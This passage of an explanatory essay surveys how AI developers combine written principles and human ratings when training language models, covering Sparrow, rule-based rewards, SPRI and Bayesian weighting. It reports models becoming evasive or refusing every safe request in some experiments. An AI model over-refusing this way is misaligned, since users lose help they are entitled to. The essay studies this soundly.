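after putting the two scores on a common scale. (Sparrow also earned smaller rewards for valid and concise replies.) The finished chatbot broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

Pairs of raters agreed more when they judged the same conversations by specific harm rules than by one general rule against harmful statements. Their agreement was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general rule, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judgements on specific rules also made better training data. A classifier trained on them ranked a rule-breaking conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label.

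The general rule was still useful for finding gaps in the specific rules. Of the 566 conversations where people tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 contained a harm that no specific rule covered.

A single breach has little effect when the rule scores are averaged. A reply that certainly follows 22 rules and certainly breaks one has an average score of 0.96 out of 1. When Sparrow generated several replies and software picked the best, Glaese and colleagues multiplied the rule scores instead, so one certain breach would reduce the product to zero. Someone who votes for 23 rules hasn't chosen between averaging and multiplying the scores.

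Judging one reply at a time, whether against a rule or with ordinary response ratings, can also miss a pattern across many replies. Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when people asked about notable scientists. In one test of social bias, where 0 means no bias, the average score on ambiguous questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning.

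OpenAI's rule-based rewards hand the questions about rules to a model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave a model too much discretion when a company has a detailed policy. They break the policy into statements that are true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's morals". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and those probabilities enter the reward:

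total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here r is the score from a reward model fitted to human ratings of helpfulness, φ₁ is the probability that the first statement is true, and w₁ is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers generate good and bad replies to each prompt and rank them according to the policy. When the model should refuse a request, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above a reply that complies. Software then adjusts the weights so that, as far as possible, each better reply outscores each worse one by at least one point.

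Suppose a user asks for help writing a threatening letter. The human-trained reward model gives the letter 1.5 and a polite refusal 0.2, because it was trained only on helpfulness. If refusing has a weight of 1 and complying a weight of −2, and the grader is certain about both replies, the letter's total becomes −0.5 and the refusal's becomes 1.2, which puts the refusal 1.7 points ahead.

Mu and colleagues compared this method with the usual alternative, in which people rate responses to safety-related prompts. Researchers on the team judged the results, knowing the policy but not which model had written each reply.

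| Human and AI feedback used in training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of helpfulness | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| The same, plus human ratings on safety | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| The same helpfulness ratings, plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns and weights them equally. The model trained on helpfulness ratings alone had a higher F1 score than the one trained with human safety ratings, so F1 is a poor guide for a developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the model trained with human safety ratings avoided disallowed content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and 69.3% for the one trained on helpfulness ratings alone.

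The human ratings also had faults that were not inherent to rating. In a first attempt, the model refused every safe request in the test set because the annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals, and the researchers had to fix the data before making the comparison. In another experiment, some annotators favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. A rule can be wrong in the same way, but a developer can find and change it more easily.

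The method needed people to label only 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. The method doesn't reduce the work of deciding on a policy, since Mu and colleagues assume the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on one. It also needs a capable grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%.

### Checklists and principles for a single prompt

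OpenAI's rules apply to every request of a given type. Since 2025, researchers have extended the approach to tasks such as medical advice by giving each prompt its own rubric. A grader model checks a response against each rubric item, and the response's points become the reward.

The number of points for each item can decide which reply scores higher. Suppose the rubric for the novelist's prompt gives five points for saying that the chapter isn't ready, three for praising something specific and two for suggesting an improvement. The blunt reply earns five points for saying the chapter isn't ready, and the gentle reply earns five for its praise and suggestion, so they tie. Making the first item worth six points would train the model towards bluntness.

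The criteria that members of the public wrote for OpenAI's CoVal dataset could serve as rewards of this kind, but writing a rubric for each prompt takes people a long time. Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *SPRI*, therefore had a model draft principles for each prompt. A second model comments on the draft and scores it from 1 to 5, and the first model revises it until it scores at least 4 or has gone through four rounds. The two models then draft and revise a response in the same way, using the principles as criteria.

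In one test, models replied to 30 Reddit posts by people in distress and tried to help them see their situation differently. GPT-4 scored how well the replies followed guidelines by professional psychologists. Llama-3.1-70B's replies scored 7.77 out of 10 without principles, 8.17 with SPRI's principles and 8.53 with the psychologists' own. SPRI scored lower than the psychologists' principles with all four models tested, although this measure favours the psychologists' principles by design. SPRI's replies scored higher for empathy with three of the four. Zhan and colleagues describe SPRI as on par with the experts.

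A second test used SPRI to write rubrics, which graders then applied to 2,780 responses that people had already rated. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the scores correlated at 0.47 with the human ratings, compared with 0.42 for the best general rubric and 0.55 for rubrics people wrote for each prompt. Rubrics for a single prompt usually helped, but people still wrote better ones. With one of the four graders, a one-line instruction to score the response from 1 to 5 did slightly better than SPRI.

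Zhan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on responses SPRI produced, then tested them on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 45% to about 56%. Most of that gain didn't require principles specific to each prompt, because training on responses guided by six generic principles raised the score to about 54%. A version of Mistral-7B that its developer had already trained to follow instructions fell from 66% to between 56% and 58%. The paper's claim that SPRI consistently beats the original models is therefore too strong.

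SPRI avoids the vagueness of a general principle, but people don't approve what it writes.

### What happens without one of the sources

Three of these projects also trained a model with one source removed, which comes closest to showing what each contributes.

Kundu and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point on the same prompts. One was trained with a reward model that used only AI feedback based on the broad principle. The other's reward model also used an equal number of human comparisons on helpfulness (97,706 of each). The model without human comparisons became evasive after about 250 training steps, and people found it less and less helpful. The other grew more helpful and was nearly as harmless as a model trained with the 2022 method.

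The missing ratings also made the first model more harmful by one measure but not by another. Crowdworkers, whom Anthropic had told to penalise evasion, gave it lower harmlessness scores late in training. But it was the least harmful of the three models in the experiment according to an automatic score that did not penalise evasion.

Glaese and colleagues instead removed the rules. Training only on people's preferences made Sparrow's replies much more popular than the original model's, but Sparrow also broke the rules more often. Adding the rule reward reduced the violations, and people still preferred Sparrow to the original. Violations were lowest when training also included conversations in which people or another model tried to provoke bad behaviour.

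Mu and colleagues removed the human-trained reward model for safety-related prompts, leaving only the rules. The resulting model refused safe requests slightly more often. This test is limited because the human-trained reward model still scored all the other prompts.

In each experiment, the model got worse at something that the remaining reward didn't cover well. These results are a good reason to cover several subjects, but they don't show that a developer needs both principles and ratings. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, the principle was about the good of humanity and the human comparisons were about helpfulness, so removing the comparisons removed a subject as well as a source of feedback. AI feedback based on a principle about helpfulness might have prevented the evasiveness too. A fairer test would be to collect principles and ratings on the same subject, then train one model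 on the principles, one on the ratings and one on both.

### Principles as voters

In these methods, the developer mostly decides how to combine the principles and ratings. DeepMind added Sparrow's two scores together, and OpenAI fitted its weights to rankings derived from its own policy. Conitzer and colleagues propose learning the combination from the people who give the feedback.

People would rank several responses and justify the ranking by rating each response on every principle in a fixed list. The woman judging the two replies to the novelist might rank the gentle one first but give it 5 out of 10 for honesty and the blunt one 9. From many such answers, the system would learn to score any response on each principle separately, and also learn how those scores combine into an overall ranking. For a new prompt, it would rank the possible responses on each principle, treat each ranking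 as a vote, and combine the votes in the way it had learned.

These answers would reveal why people disagree. If two people rank the replies differently because they mean different things by honesty, their honesty scores will differ. If they give the same scores but still rank the replies differently, they have different priorities. A developer who saw only their rankings couldn't tell these cases apart.

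But the justifications may not be the real reasons, so the system could attribute a choice to kindness when it depended on response length. The wording of the menu could also matter. If it listed both "be honest" and "be truthful", with one vote each, honesty would count twice.

Somebody also has to choose the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner. The proposal is a sketch and includes no experiments.

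### Inferring one set of weights from both answers

Probability theory offers another way to combine the two kinds of feedback. It treats a person's answers about principles and her choices between responses as evidence about the same hidden weights:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × P(principle answers given w) × P(choices given w)

Here w is a possible set of weights. The prior is how probable w seemed before she answered anything, and the posterior is how probable it is afterwards. The last term is the product of the probabilities of her separate choices. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". After calculating the right-hand side for every possible w, the analyst divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

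Suppose the woman judging the novelist's replies has one of two sets of weights, which start out equally probable: 0.7 on honesty and 0.3 on kindness, or 0.4 on honesty and 0.6 on kindness. She says that honesty matters more to her, then chooses the gentle reply, B.

With the earlier scores for honesty and kindness, honesty-first weights give the blunt reply, A, a total of 0.75 and B a total of 0.62. Kindness-first weights give A 0.60 and B 0.74. To allow for inconsistent choices, let

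P(she picks B) = sigmoid(10 × (B's total − A's total))

She then picks B with a probability of 0.21 if she puts honesty first and 0.80 if she puts kindness first. Her choice of B therefore suggests that she puts kindness first, although she ranked honesty higher. The result depends on how often people's rankings match their true weights.

| Assumed reliability of her ranking | Honesty first | Kindness first | Posterior probability of honesty first |
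|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.19 | 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.08 | 0.71 |

An analyst who assumes that rankings are 70% reliable would conclude that she probably puts kindness first, while one who assumes 90% would conclude the opposite from the same two answers. The conclusion changes at about 79%.

The probability that she puts honesty first also depends on how closely her choices are assumed to follow the weights. Replacing the 10 in the formula with 5 makes her choices follow the weights less closely and, at 70% reliability, raises that probability from 0.38 to 0.55.

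More choices would reduce the influence of the ranking. Even at 90% reliability, if she picked the gentle reply again in a second pair with the same scores, the probability that she puts honesty first would fall from 0.71 to 0.39. But that calculation treats her choices as independent evidence. If she picked both gentle replies because they were longer, the analyst would misread both choices and become more confident without learning anything about kindness.

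The reliability of her ranking of the values is hard to estimate from data. Asking her to rank them again would measure only her consistency. The analyst could instead test which assumed reliability best predicts her future choices. But that would treat her choices as the standard for judging her principles, and whether they should be is one of the questions in dispute.

The formula also assumes that the same set of weights produced both answers. The experiments on responsibility and law suggest that people may really judge general questions and particular cases differently. If the woman wants honesty as a general policy but kindness for this novelist, a single posterior would describe neither view.

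### Current practice in the laboratories

Principles now enter training at more points than in 2022. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to help produce training data, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings serve much the same purpose as the AI feedback in the original method.

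OpenAI has used written specifications more directly in its o1 reasoning models. Guan and colleagues describe the technique, deliberative alignment, as teaching a model to reason explicitly through safety specifications before it answers. The model therefore uses the rules when it responds, as well as during training.

Ratings haven't disappeared. As the GPT-4o update of 2025 showed, OpenAI has also trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other reward signals.

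In its announcement, Anthropic didn't say how many of Claude's rankings people check, or how much those rankings count compared with human ratings. OpenAI didn't publish the weights its reward signals had before or after that update. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the written principles or the human ratings prevail when a popular response breaks a principle.

A developer can also discard disagreement before any weighting begins. Halpern and colleagues report that when people disagree about which of two responses is better, many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice. If 51 out of 100 people choose the gentle reply to the novelist, the reward model receives the same label as if all 100 had chosen it.
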